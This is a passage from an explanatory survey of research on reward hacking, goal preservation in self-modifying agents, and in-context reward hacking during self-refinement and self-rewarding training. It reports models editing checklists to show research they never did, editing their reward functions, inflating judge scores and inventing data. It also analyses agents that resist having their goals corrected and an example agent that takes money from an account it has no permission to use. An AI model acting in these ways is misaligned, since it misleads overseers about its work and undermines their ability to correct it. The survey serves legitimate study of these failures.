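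They argue that the bound stays just as large. If the environment is deterministic and the outcomes in a cell are always either all attainable or all unattainable, a cell is exactly as hard to reach as any single outcome in it.

That seems doubtful for broad cells. "The grid runs much as it does today" covers an enormous number of detailed histories, and a capable agent could nearly always bring about one of them, even if each one is very unlikely. The bound uses the easiest cell, so a single cell like this would reduce $1/p_{\text{att}}$ to about 1. In the example above, the requirement would fall from 9 billion bits to 9 bits.

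A designer who uses this escape and ranks "much as it does today" highest gets an agent that adds little. Marklund and colleagues are mainly concerned with ambitious objectives such as curing cancer, where the designer wants something that nobody knows how to do and can't simply point to the present. Their argument therefore looks more convincing for ambitious objectives than for fixed objectives in general, although the partition theorem doesn't include this distinction.

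The partition version also doesn't allow for partial similarity, where, for example, learning about blackouts reveals something about water shortages. Marklund and colleagues leave this to future work.

### Why not patch the failures?

Designers usually respond to reward hacking by closing the loophole. Marklund and colleagues agree that designers can typically patch a reward function against any particular failure once someone has identified it, so no single bad outcome is inevitable. But there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

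After a patch, the agent moves on to the highest-ranked outcome it can still attain. If only one outcome in a million is acceptable and the proxy contains no information about which, the designer should expect to need about a million patches. Generalisation would reduce this number, because one patch could rule out a whole class of failures. But the designer still has to discover each class, and if she does so after deployment, the harm has already happened.

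The theorem also doesn't cover updating the objective during use, because it applies to an objective that the designer fixes before the agent learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues consider such updates one of the more promising ways to avoid the problem.

### Goldilocks' Law

Another approach is to limit the optimisation. Marklund and colleagues consider an agent that starts from a random mixture of the best uninformed policies and trades expected proxy reward against KL divergence from that mixture. A parameter $\lambda$ sets the proxy's weight, so a small $\lambda$ keeps the agent close to the starting mixture.

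They prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law, which states that however few bits the designer can communicate, some proxy and some positive $\lambda$ give a better expected result than $V_0$. The only condition is that some uninformed policies may turn out better than others. Even a vague hint about what the designer wants can tilt the agent slightly towards better policies, and a slight tilt is too weak to lead it to strange outcomes.

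The theorem shows that a suitable $\lambda$ exists for at least one proxy, but it doesn't give the value of $\lambda$, and the improvement may be tiny. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, so general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation. They think it plausible that, under strong optimisation, the true objective gets worse as the proxy improves.

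Their claim about the breaking point is roughly right for real systems but too strong in general. Gao and colleagues could predict the peak gold reward for proxies of different sizes, but only because they could measure the gold reward. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the permitted divergence grow with $\log(pM)$. This helps developers adjust the limit as data accumulate, but those who don't know $p$ still have to guess the initial limit. A rough guess will do if the peak is as flat as in the best-of-$n$ example, but it would work badly with changes as sudden as those in the traffic simulator.

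### Most recorded cases are benign

Marklund and colleagues note that most examples of reward hacking in earlier work are benign, and that designers can typically fix the objective. They don't regard this as evidence against their theorem, because the theorem describes an agent that knows exactly what its environment allows and maximises its proxy without mistakes. Under their conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe, and the danger comes from competent optimisation. They add that developers often stop training early and then deploy the system with fixed weights, so it isn't explicitly maximising anything once deployed.

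The mild failures seen so far fit their account, but they fit equally well with the idea that human preferences are structured enough for a modest amount of data to suffice. The measured curves can't be used to tell which explanation is right. They show true reward falling from a peak as optimisation continues, but only in language models that could do little except write answers. A better test would be to give increasingly capable agents the same fixed proxy in a rich simulated environment and measure the true objective separately. If the failures stayed mild as the agents became better at planning, that would be evidence against the assumptions behind the theorem.

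## Would a system that can rewrite itself keep its goal?

Marklund and colleagues assumed that a proxy stays fixed once the designer gives it to the agent, but an agent that can edit its own code might change the proxy. A traffic-control program told to minimise mean delay could replace that goal with something easier to achieve, or alter it by accident while trying to speed up its code.

### Judging a new goal by the old one

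The best-known argument that such an agent would keep its goal comes from Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*. He explained it with a chess robot in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The robot chooses whichever actions it expects to lead to the most good chess.
2. One thing it can do is change its own software. Such a change affects everything it does afterwards, so a better search algorithm is worth a great deal to it and an accidental change of goal could cost it just as much.
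3. To decide whether to adopt a new goal, the robot predicts what it would do with that goal and scores the prediction. It still has its old goal when it makes this decision, so it scores by the old goal.
4. A robot that also cared about checkers would play less chess. By its present goal the change looks bad, so the robot resists it.

How good a goal is makes no difference to whether the system keeps it. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) describes a hypothetical paperclip maximiser considering whether to preserve ecosystems instead. The agent judges each goal by how many paperclips it would lead to, so it goes on making paperclips however good the case for ecosystems is.

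In exceptional cases, an agent serves its present goal best by changing it. Omohundro gives the example of an agent that deters attacks by acquiring a desire for revenge and letting others see it. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) points out that an agent might also change its goals so that it always honours contracts, which would make other agents more willing to deal with it. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) describes a system that has become very poor and accepts payment to make promoting a marketer's products one of its goals.

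Omohundro considered such situations rare and artificial. They seem less so if many AI agents bargain and can inspect each other's code. Even then, each agent judges a change to its goal by the goal it has now.

### Three kinds of agent

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, formalised the argument and found that whether it holds depends on how the agent scores its plans. In their model, an agent at step $t$ chooses both an ordinary action and its utility function for the next step, $u_{t+1}$. Each step yields a utility between 0 and 1, and a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 makes later steps count for less.

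They define three kinds of agent:

- A **hedonistic** agent scores each future moment by the goal it will have at that moment.
- An **ignorant** agent scores the future by its current goal, but predicts its own behaviour as if the rewrite would have no effect on it.
- A **realistic** agent also scores by its current goal, and it foresees that its later self will act on the new one.

In symbols, the three agents maximise

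$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-t}u_{k+1}\right], \qquad \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-t}u_{t}\right] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-t}u_{t}\right].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}$ assumes that the agent will go on choosing actions as it does now, and $\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}$ takes the rewrite into account.

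Everitt and colleagues use the example of an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward for winning. A bug lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose it has ten games left, would win six of them if it kept its goal, and would win none if it stopped caring about its moves. Ignoring discounting, the agents score their options like this:

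| Agent | Keep the goal | Switch to "always 1" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Switches |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 6 | 0 | Keeps the goal |

The hedonistic agent switches because every game will then count as a success. The ignorant agent expects to play just as well after switching, so it may switch by accident. Only the realistic agent notices that its later self would lose all ten games.

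A hedonistic agent that has changed its goal might care only about staying on and stopping anyone from restoring the old goal. Ring and Orseau found something similar in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, where reinforcement learners whose environment can edit their code come to resemble agents that exist only to survive. The hedonistic agent might instead not care about being shut down. Everitt and colleagues did not work out when each of these would happen.

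### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem concerns the realistic agent. Let $\pi_1$ be its original policy and $\pi_t$ the policy it has at step $t$, after any number of rewrites. If $\pi_1$ is optimal by the realistic standard, then for every history $h$ that the agent can reach,

$$Q_1(h\,\pi_t(h)) = Q_1(h\,\pi_1(h)),$$

where $Q_1$ is the expected value of an action by the original goal. So whatever the agent has turned itself into, its next action is as good by the original goal as the one its original policy would have chosen.

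The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the agent installed a successor that would act worse, by the original goal, after some possible observation. The agent gives every possible observation a nonzero probability, so the successor would have a lower expected value than the original policy. Installing it would therefore not have been optimal, which contradicts the assumption that the agent chooses optimally. The same reasoning applies to every later rewrite.

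The theorem still allows harmless rewrites, such as replacing slow code with faster code that behaves the same way. In a toy simulation in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), for example, an agent that made cars was in several cases indifferent between two actions that produced the same number of cars, even though one of them also changed its reward function.

Several conditions limit the result, though. The agent has to maximise perfectly and know which of its actions will modify it. Its observations also can't depend on its rewrites. This rules out Omohundro's exceptions, in which, for example, an enemy backs off after seeing that the agent has given itself a desire for revenge. The theorem also covers only changes to the utility function. A realistic chess agent would refuse to redefine winning, but it might still hack the chess program to report wins without changing its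 own goal.

Keeping the goal is also a problem if the goal was wrong from the start. A realistic agent told to maximise mean speed would resist an engineer who tried to replace that goal with journey time. Everitt and colleagues point out that if the designers meant the agent to refine its goal as it learned about people, it would have an incentive to rewrite itself so that it stopped learning. If the goal is a proxy of the kind that Marklund and colleagues studied, preserving it also preserves its mistakes.

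*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* challenges the idea that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. It argues that an agent that abandons a goal doesn't thereby fail to take the means to its goals, because it no longer has that goal. One reply is that the agent still has the goal when it decides to abandon it, and that the decision is a bad one judged by that goal.

The reply works for a realistic agent, whose scoring rule has this standard built in. It is weaker against the claim about rationality in general, because the hedonistic agent maximises its score just as competently and yet abandons its goal at the first opportunity. Goal preservation therefore seems to result from one way of building an agent.

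An agent may also have several goals. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) notes that self-preservation may help with one goal without helping with all of an agent's goals taken together. The same seems true of preserving a goal. A robot that wants to play chess and to please its owner might agree to learn checkers, but it would still have a reason to protect its combination of goals.

### Agents that make mistakes

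No real system maximises perfectly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens to the theorem when an agent has a small flaw. They considered four flaws, with $\epsilon$ as the size of the error in the first three:

- An **$\epsilon$-optimiser** may choose an option whose total discounted value is up to $\epsilon$ below the best.
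- An **$\epsilon$-misaligned** agent has a utility function that differs from the correct one by up to $\epsilon$ in any situation.
- An **$\epsilon$-ignorant** agent's probabilities for what will happen next are off by up to $\epsilon$.
- An **impatient** agent discounts the future more heavily than it should.

The last three agents optimise perfectly with slightly wrong information. Rewriting themselves doesn't make them worse over time, because they reject every successor that would do worse by their own slightly mistaken judgement.

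The $\epsilon$-optimiser can deteriorate exponentially. Compared with its original policy, the value it can expect to lose from step $t$ onwards may be as large as

$$\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right),$$

give or take a factor of $\gamma$. The second term is the most that any agent could have, so at that point it has lost everything.

Suppose that $\gamma = 0.9$, so that the most an agent can have is 10, and that $\epsilon = 0.01$.

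| Step $t$ | Weight of step $t$ at the start | Possible loss from step $t$ onwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 11 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| 23 | 0.098 | 0.10 |
| 45 | 0.0097 | 1.03 |
| 67 | 0.00096 | 10 (everything) |

The possible loss compounds at about 11 per cent per step, and a single mistake can be enough to cause it. Valued from the first step, everything from step 67 onwards is worth at most $10 \times 0.00096$, or 0.0096, which is less than the permitted error of 0.01. The agent could therefore install a successor that works perfectly for 66 steps and is useless afterwards, and it would still count as an $\epsilon$-optimiser when it made the choice.

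Discounting causes this result. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and an error in the same proportion (0.1 out of a possible 100), the total loss becomes possible only at step 689. With a fixed end date and no discounting, the expected loss would stay at $\epsilon$ throughout by the same reasoning, though Tětek and colleagues left that case to future work. They add that the loss needn't worry anyone who really cares that little about the future. It is a problem when designers care about the long term and added the discount only to make the calculations manageable.

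The result also depends on the agent being nearly optimal only at the start. If every successor were an $\epsilon$-optimiser too, the loss would never exceed $\epsilon$. A designer could in principle check each successor, but Tětek and colleagues assume that nobody does. They also assume that the agent can make any modification at any time. They describe the worst case and don't claim that every such agent would reach it.

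The loss from limited knowledge doesn't grow, but it can still be large. With the same numbers, the bound for the misaligned agent is $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma) = 0.2$, while for the ignorant agent it is about 1.65 out of 10. The bound for misalignment also requires the utility function to be nearly right in every situation. In the railway example of Cross and colleagues, the agent was wrong about only one setting of the switches, but it rated a crash at 1 when people rated it at 0. That makes $\epsilon$ equal to 1, so the bound no longer rules out any loss.

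### When the agent's model of the world changes

Even if an agent never rewrites its goal, the goal can stop being well defined when the agent's model of the world changes. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) describes an agent that aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature and understands temperature as the movement of atoms. If the agent replaces classical physics with quantum physics, its new model may contain no atoms, leaving the goal undefined. He calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is an agent's model of what its environment contains.

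A traffic controller could have the same problem with the word "vehicle". Suppose its first model treats traffic as a stream of identical vehicles, and its goal is to minimise their total delay. It then adopts a better model that distinguishes cars, buses, bicycles, delivery robots and the people inside or on them.

At one junction, 20 cars with one person each are waiting on one road, and a bus with 40 passengers is waiting on the other. Whichever group goes second waits an extra minute. If "vehicle" now means a motorised object, the controller should let the cars go first, because that delays one vehicle instead of 20. If "vehicle" was standing in for a traveller, the bus should go first, because that delays 20 people instead of 40. Realistic scoring doesn't settle this, because the controller can't judge the two readings by its current goal until it has decided what that goal means.

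de Blanc proposed a way to translate the goal automatically. The agent looks for a function $\phi$ that turns each state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old one. If $U$ is the old utility function, the new one is $U \circ \phi$, meaning that the agent translates a state back into the old model and scores it there.

To find a good $\phi$, a program also looks for a translation in the other direction and makes the two models agree as closely as possible. Translating a state into the other model, predicting an action's effect there, and translating the result back should give nearly the same prediction as the original model. The two models should also predict similar sensor readings. The program measures disagreement by KL divergence, which Gao and colleagues also used to measure how far a language model had moved from its starting point.

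He tested this on an agent whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent's first model of the corridor has four positions, and its corrected model has five. In the best of ten runs, the program matched the ends in one model to the same ends in the other, and split the new middle position about equally between the two old middle positions. The translated goal was still to stand at the right-hand end, which seems correct.

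The corridor is among the easiest problems of this kind, and de Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. A more basic problem is that the method uses only the structure of the two models. That could be enough to identify which things in the new model behave like the old vehicles, but it doesn't show that the engineers counted vehicles because they cared about the people in them.

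An agent can avoid the crisis if its goal refers only to its own sensor readings, which mean the same thing before and after the change. Everitt and colleagues use utility functions of this kind, which depend only on the agent's actions and observations. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people care about the outside world, and a sensor reading is a proxy that the agent may be able to manipulate. Goals about sensor readings therefore seem easier to keep stable than goals about the world, but also easier to cheat.

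### Learners that rewrite how they learn

*On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) is a theoretical study of whether a system that keeps rewriting itself can still learn. The agents in the study change their own learning process whenever they can prove that the change gives an immediate gain by their own measure.

One of their examples is a program that sorts numbers into two classes by fitting a polynomial, and can raise the polynomial's degree whenever this seems to help. Each increase may improve the fit to the program's existing data. But a polynomial of degree 19 can fit any labelling of 20 different numbers, including a random one, so a perfect fit to 20 examples is no evidence that the program will classify the next number correctly.

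Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying learner keeps its general guarantee of learning from enough data if and only if all the rules it could ever reach, taken together, have a bounded VC dimension. The VC dimension of a family of rules is the largest number of data points that the family can label in every possible way. The guarantee is demanding because it has to hold for any source of data. Large neural networks often do well on new examples without any useful guarantee of this kind, so a system that loses the guarantee may still learn.

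They propose a "Two-Gate" rule for accepting a change. The new version has to stay within a family of limited capacity, fixed in advance, and it has to reduce the error on separate validation data by at least $2\varepsilon_V + \tau$. The term $\varepsilon_V$ allows for chance variation in the validation data, and $\tau$ is the smallest real improvement worth having.

Every accepted change lowers the true error by at least $\tau$, so self-improvement must eventually stop. A system that starts with an error of 30 per cent, in a family whose best rule has an error of 10 per cent, can accept at most ten changes if $\tau$ is 2 per cent. But the acceptance rule rejects many real improvements. If the capacity limit is 20 and there are 10,000 validation examples, $\varepsilon_V$ is roughly 5 per cent (ignoring constants), so a change would have to cut the measured error by about 12 percentage points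 to be accepted.

The rule works only if the agent can't weaken it. An agent that is allowed to edit its own acceptance rule has a reason to loosen it, and a second rule protecting the first would need protection too. Wang and colleagues suggest making the rule impossible to change, enforcing it from outside, or requiring every change to the rule to preserve the same limit, but they don't claim to have solved the problem.

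This work bears on goal preservation only indirectly, because a bounded learner can still have a bad goal. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) makes the connection through human feedback, which a system also has to learn from. If its rewrites have damaged its ability to generalise from a limited number of corrections, people may no longer be able to fix its goal. A realistic agent resists correction to protect its present goal, but this system would fail to learn from correction even without a motive to resist it.

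Other work looks at the handover from one version to the next. Research on "tiling agents", which began around 2013, studies how an agent could justify trusting a successor it can't fully simulate. *SAHOO* (2026) proposes a practical check that a measure of goal drift stays below a learned threshold throughout the cycles of improvement. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) adds that a system that revises its method of choosing successors needs fresh checks, because guarantees for the old method don't automatically cover the new one.

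### Do these arguments apply to trained networks?

Omohundro thought his argument applied to any sufficiently powerful goal-seeking system, and he explicitly included neural networks. He expected such systems to become more like expected utility maximisers as they improved themselves. For example, an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles for ever and waste its resources. An agent that examined its own design would want to remove such faults, then write down its goal explicitly and protect it.

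Everitt and colleagues also hoped their results would guide practice, since designers build many general AI systems around reinforcement learning and value functions. A system may be able to resist a change without a utility function written in code, if it can predict what it would do after retraining and prefers what it does now.

Other proponents applied the argument more narrowly. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* applies it to a future kind of AI whose utility function assigns value to states of the world. It excludes the reinforcement learners of its day, which seek only to maximise expected reward and might therefore hijack their own reward function.

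Today, developers usually decide when to change a network's weights, so ordinary training can change the network's goal without its approval. Everitt and colleagues don't count a learning algorithm that updates its behaviour from experience as self-modifying, because one fixed rule still determines how it responds to each history. Their theorem therefore doesn't show that a goal survives training.

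A network that tried to protect its goal would also have trouble identifying it. Nobody can yet read a complete goal off a large network's weights, and there is little reason to think the network can. It would therefore struggle to tell which edits to itself were safe, which the theorem requires it to do. The pressure towards consistency that Omohundro describes may also be weak. He says a system would remove its irrationalities if doing so didn't take too many resources, but a language model with slightly circular preferences may never encounter anyone who exploits them.

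Whatever its architecture, a system seems to have a reason to resist a change to its goal if it foresees the effects of the change and judges them by its present goal. Whether training produces systems that do both is an empirical question that can't be settled by the theorems. The analysis by Tětek and colleagues may seem closer to current systems because it allows for mistakes, but nobody has measured its $\epsilon$ for a language model, and it isn't clear that such a model has a discount factor.

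Current self-modifying agents mostly edit their prompts, code, tools and stored memories rather than their weights. A summary that drops half of the original instruction is probably a more immediate threat to their goals than a deliberate decision to adopt new ones. Researchers can test for this kind of loss without first settling whether the agent has a utility function.

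## What happens when a model refines its work against its own judgement?

A language model can end up optimising the wrong thing by revising an essay to get a better rating from a judge, which is often the same model. This can happen without the model editing its goal, code or weights.

In self-refinement, a model writes a draft, then a second prompt tells it to score the draft and suggest improvements. The model uses the draft, score and criticism to write a new draft, and the cycle repeats. According to *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026), an early version of this method, Self-Refine (2023), brought clear gains on qualitative tasks but almost none in mathematical reasoning. Its developers measured some of those gains using GPT-4's scores, so part of the evidence also depends on a model's judgement.

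A language model's output depends on its context (the text it is given) as well as its weights, so the loop can apply optimisation pressure without changing the weights as training does. Each criticism shows the model what would earn a higher score, so if the judge overvalues solemn closing sentences, later drafts will tend to have more of them. When the judge's score rises in this way while quality stalls or falls, researchers call it in-context reward hacking.

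### Five rounds of essay editing

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan and colleagues, 2024) tested self-refinement on 23 human-written college application essays. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 acted as both author and judge, revising each essay five times and scoring it from 1 to 10 on grammar and punctuation, depth, detail, style and overall quality. The author and judge could each see one or three previous rounds, which gave four settings and 92 runs per model.

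The researchers also hired 23 people with humanities backgrounds to score the drafts using the same rubric. Three of them read each draft, and nobody saw two drafts from the same run or any of the judge's comments. Another "offline" judge used the same model and instructions but had no access to the history.

With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then climbed and levelled off well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. On the other criteria, human scores stopped improving after the first revision or fell towards the end.

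In one sample run, an essay's scores rose with little improvement in the writing. A student had written about failing to get a choral speaking team to attend practice. The judge gave the essay 5 for detail and said it lacked vivid sensory descriptions. The author model mostly reworded it, so that wind which "was howling so loudly" now "howled loudly". The judge raised the score for detail to 8 and praised the vivid descriptions. The next draft added a few adjectives and two closing sentences about leadership, and the score for depth rose from 7 to 9.

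### Was it the essay or the history?

Jane Pan and colleagues suggest that an author and judge built on the same model share blind spots, so the loop moves towards essays that both overrate. But the offline judge was also the same model, and its scores stayed close to the human ones, so the essays alone can't have been very deceptive. Seeing the history seems to have caused most of the overrating, perhaps because a judge that sees its own advice followed by a draft that responds to it tends to score the draft as an improvement.

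This explanation is also incomplete. The judge's scores clearly diverged from the human ones only when the author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, and the gap was wider when both saw three. When one saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap wasn't statistically significant, yet a judge that sees three rounds can read its own advice regardless of how many the author sees. With only 23 essays per setting, the test could easily have missed a real gap, so somebody would need to repeat this result before designers could rely on unequal histories as a safeguard.

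The problem was milder with GPT-4. Its judge scored the middle drafts too high, but human scores rose again in the later rounds.

### Refining outputs and refining policies

Alexander Pan, who also led the traffic experiments, and colleagues (2024) studied deployed models in *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*. In one experiment, a model repeatedly revised tweets to increase engagement while simulated people reacted to them, and the tweets became more toxic. Jane Pan and colleagues distinguish this from their own result because toxicity was a side effect on a second objective, whereas the judge and human raters in their study used the same criteria. But if the true objective includes not spreading abuse, the tweet experiment is another case of a proxy that leaves out something people value.

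Alexander Pan and colleagues call this output refinement, because the model revises something it has produced. In policy refinement, the model uses feedback to change how it goes about a task. For example, an agent whose payment fails for lack of funds might take money from an account it has no permission to use. Someone who checked only whether the bill was paid would miss the unauthorised withdrawal.

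*Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) showed that reflection can lead a model to this kind of workaround. In one task, the model earned a high reward only if it edited a checklist to show research it hadn't done. After each low-scoring attempt, a program showed the model its reward, asked it to reflect on how to do better, and let it try again while able to see its earlier attempts.

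GPT-4o mini never cheated in 10,000 independent attempts, but it cheated in 2 per cent of runs with reflection. Ten independent attempts per run would almost never have produced this rate, so reflection must have contributed. More capable models cheated more often and after fewer rounds, at rates of up to 97 per cent.

The task offered no honest way to earn a high reward, so these figures don't measure how often a reflective model would cheat when honest work could also earn one. None of the models edited its own reward function through reflection alone. When the researchers trained GPT-4o mini on successful attempts at a series of such tasks, it edited its reward function very rarely in two of the three training runs that used reflection, and never in the runs that used single attempts.

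### Do newer models refine their work better?

These 2024 experiments used models that are now several generations old. The newer experiments described here answer parts of the question, but none repeats the essay test with current models and human readers.

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems from law, the humanities, mathematics and other fields. The models could revise their answers over five turns, and GPT-4.1 checked each answer against about ten criteria. When the models had to find their own mistakes, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 31 per cent and gained only 1.8 points from revising, while DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1 points. When told which criteria its answers had missed, Claude Opus 4.1 reached 98.4 per cent, a gain of almost 80 points.

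The missed criteria partly reveal the answer, so this comparison exaggerates the value of ordinary feedback. Still, it suggests that models could often fix faults they couldn't find. *FinLFQA* (2025) found that a model's own feedback lowered the quality of its long answers to financial questions, and this held for every model tested.

In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, Rohan Alexander (2026) studied seven newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. Each model wrote small data science projects, each with code and a paper, and revised them twice after receiving marks on a 26-item rubric. Every model graded all the projects, including its own. The average mark rose from 59 to 76 per cent, and most of the gain came from the first revision.

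Much of this gain didn't depend on the grader's comments. When the six models other than the writer did the marking, projects started at 58 per cent. They reached 73 per cent with feedback, and 65 per cent when the writer had the same extra time but no feedback. Excluding Claude Haiku 4.5, which often invented its data until a grader flagged it, the final marks were 78 per cent with feedback and 74 per cent without. In the last round, about half of the score changes were smaller than the variation in the grader's marks when it marked the same project again.

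The models differed greatly in how they marked their own final projects:

| Model | Average mark from the other six (per cent) | Own mark compared with that average (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94 | −7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 93 | −3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 86 | −1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 86 | +8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 71 | +23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45 | +37 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 36 | +4 |

The best writers undervalued their work, partly because they were strict in general, since the models that marked themselves generously also tended to mark others generously. The graders saw only the current files and a record of whether the code ran, much like the offline judge in the essay experiment, so the study did not test the condition that had inflated scores the most.

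No human marked the models' projects, so some of the improvement might come from targeting the rubric better. Rohan Alexander also planted faults in a finished project and had all seven models grade it again. Six of them gave zero to a copy with invented data, while Haiku gave it 100 per cent. But when the headline finding was wrong, the average mark fell only from 95 to 92 per cent. A model refining its work against these graders would therefore gain little by correcting its main result.

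*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a clearer recent case of hacking without any change in weights. A program rewrote another model's prompt to satisfy a judge that checked explanations of software defects. The program added an instruction to begin every explanation with boilerplate full of terms the judge rewarded. The pass rate rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, according to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, but the model became no more precise at identifying defects.

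### Favouritism or confusion?

A model may give its own bad answer a high mark because it favours itself, or because it can't tell that the answer is bad. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated these explanations by looking at questions where the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's. They measured how often the judge still preferred its own answer, then replaced that answer with an equally inferior one from a third model and measured again. They counted as favouritism only how much more often the judge preferred its own answer than the replacement.

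On average, they attribute about 90 per cent of the self-preference measured in earlier studies to the judge's uncertainty, and about half of the earlier results lost statistical significance. The results for the Qwen2.5 family on one set of open-ended questions are more worrying. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, preferred its own inferior answer 49.8 per cent of the time, but showed no favouritism once the researchers corrected for uncertainty. The 32-billion-parameter model was a better judge overall and did so only 22.3 per cent of the time, but it was more biased towards its own answers, as 11.9 percentage points remained after the correction.

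A high mark for bad work steers refinement the wrong way whatever its cause, but the remedy depends on whether the cause is favouritism or confusion. Using a judge from another model family might remove favouritism, but it won't help with confusion if the same questions are hard for that judge too.

### Training on one's own verdicts

Self-rewarding training updates a model's weights using its own judgements, so the model learns to produce whatever it rates highly. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3 models answer grade-school maths problems, judge the answers without seeing the correct ones, and train on the answers they preferred. Zhou also checked the answers against the correct ones, but kept the results hidden from the models and out of the training.

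The share of a 4-billion-parameter model's answers that the judge accepted rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20 per cent. When Zhou used the same training method but rewarded correct answers, accuracy rose by about 3 points and the judge's verdicts did not become more inflated. The problem therefore came from rewarding the judge's approval.

If a fraction $a$ of answers are correct, and the judge accepts a fraction $t$ of correct answers and $f$ of wrong ones, the gap between its pass rate and the truth is

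$$at + (1-a)f - a = (1-a)f - a(1-t) \leq 1-a.$$

The gap can therefore reach 80 points for a model that is right 20 per cent of the time, but only 16 for one that is right 84 per cent of the time. Zhou had kept accuracy low by suppressing the models' reasoning. When they could reason before answering, the gap was only 9 to 13 points. Self-rewarding training therefore seems most dangerous on problems that a model usually gets wrong, which are also the ones where developers most want it to improve.

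In the essay experiment, removing the history mostly fixed the problem with the judge. It wouldn't have helped here, because the wrong answers had become more convincing in themselves. Judges that had taken no part in the training also accepted them. A panel of three judges from different model families still accepted 55 per cent of the wrong answers, even though all three had to agree. The failure isn't inevitable, since it appeared in only three of five runs when Zhou repeated the experiment with a Gemma model.

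Another method replaces the judge with a vote. The model answers a question several times, and training rewards the most common answer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, under this reward, the model converges on its most common answer to each question, whether or not that answer is correct.

This can still raise accuracy. Suppose there are ten questions. On seven, the right answer is the most common one and the model gives it 60 per cent of the time. On the other three, it gives the right answer 30 per cent of the time and a wrong one more often. Its average accuracy is

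$$0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.51.$$

Once the model has fully converged, it always gets the same seven of the ten questions right and the other three wrong, so its accuracy rises to 70 per cent and stays there.

In practice, accuracy eventually falls. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) found that voting at first worked as well as training on correct answers, but training collapsed after about 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings, while the reward kept rising. The model had presumably found answers that were easier to agree on. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a model that reasoned correctly but submitted "0" as its final answer to reach consensus.

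*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested voting and a reward for the model's own confidence. Both failed under prolonged training, except that voting remained stable in one model specialised in maths. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines when such rewards can replace verification and describes the question of when they work as unsettled.

Self-training can succeed for a while, particularly if the judge improves too. In *Towards Agentic Self-Learning LLMs in Search Environment* (2025), a search agent hacked a fixed judge, but hacked it much less when the judge also trained on data the system had generated. Progress then levelled off, apparently at the limit of what the judge could verify. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) trained a judge of image-based answers on data the judge had generated, and the judge's benchmark scores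 rose over four rounds.

### Does capability help or hurt?

GPT-4 inflated its essay scores less than GPT-3.5 did, and the best models in Rohan Alexander's study marked their own work down. But more capable models falsified the checklist more often, and larger networks exploited traffic proxies that smaller ones didn't. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found that reward hacking appeared only above a certain model size, together with the ability to predict what a flawed evaluator would accept.

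These findings are compatible because capability helps the author and the judge in different ways. A more capable model is less likely to reward empty revisions when it judges, but it also finds the judge's remaining weaknesses faster when it writes. In the checklist task, the reward rule was fixed, so greater capability improved only the author. In self-refinement, the same model is both author and judge, so the outcome depends on which ability grows faster.

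Zhou's results suggest that a judge doesn't automatically catch wrong answers. After self-rewarding training, the judges accepted about 90 per cent of wrong answers from models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters alike. These models were small and had their reasoning suppressed, so the result may not carry over to frontier systems.

Rohan Alexander varied the writer and grader separately. The other models gave GPT-6 Sol's final projects 91 per cent when Haiku had supervised the revisions and 95 per cent when Opus 5.5 had. A weak grader may have held back a strong writer slightly, but each pairing had only three runs. Repeating the experiment with human marks would show whether strong writers learn to exploit weak graders.

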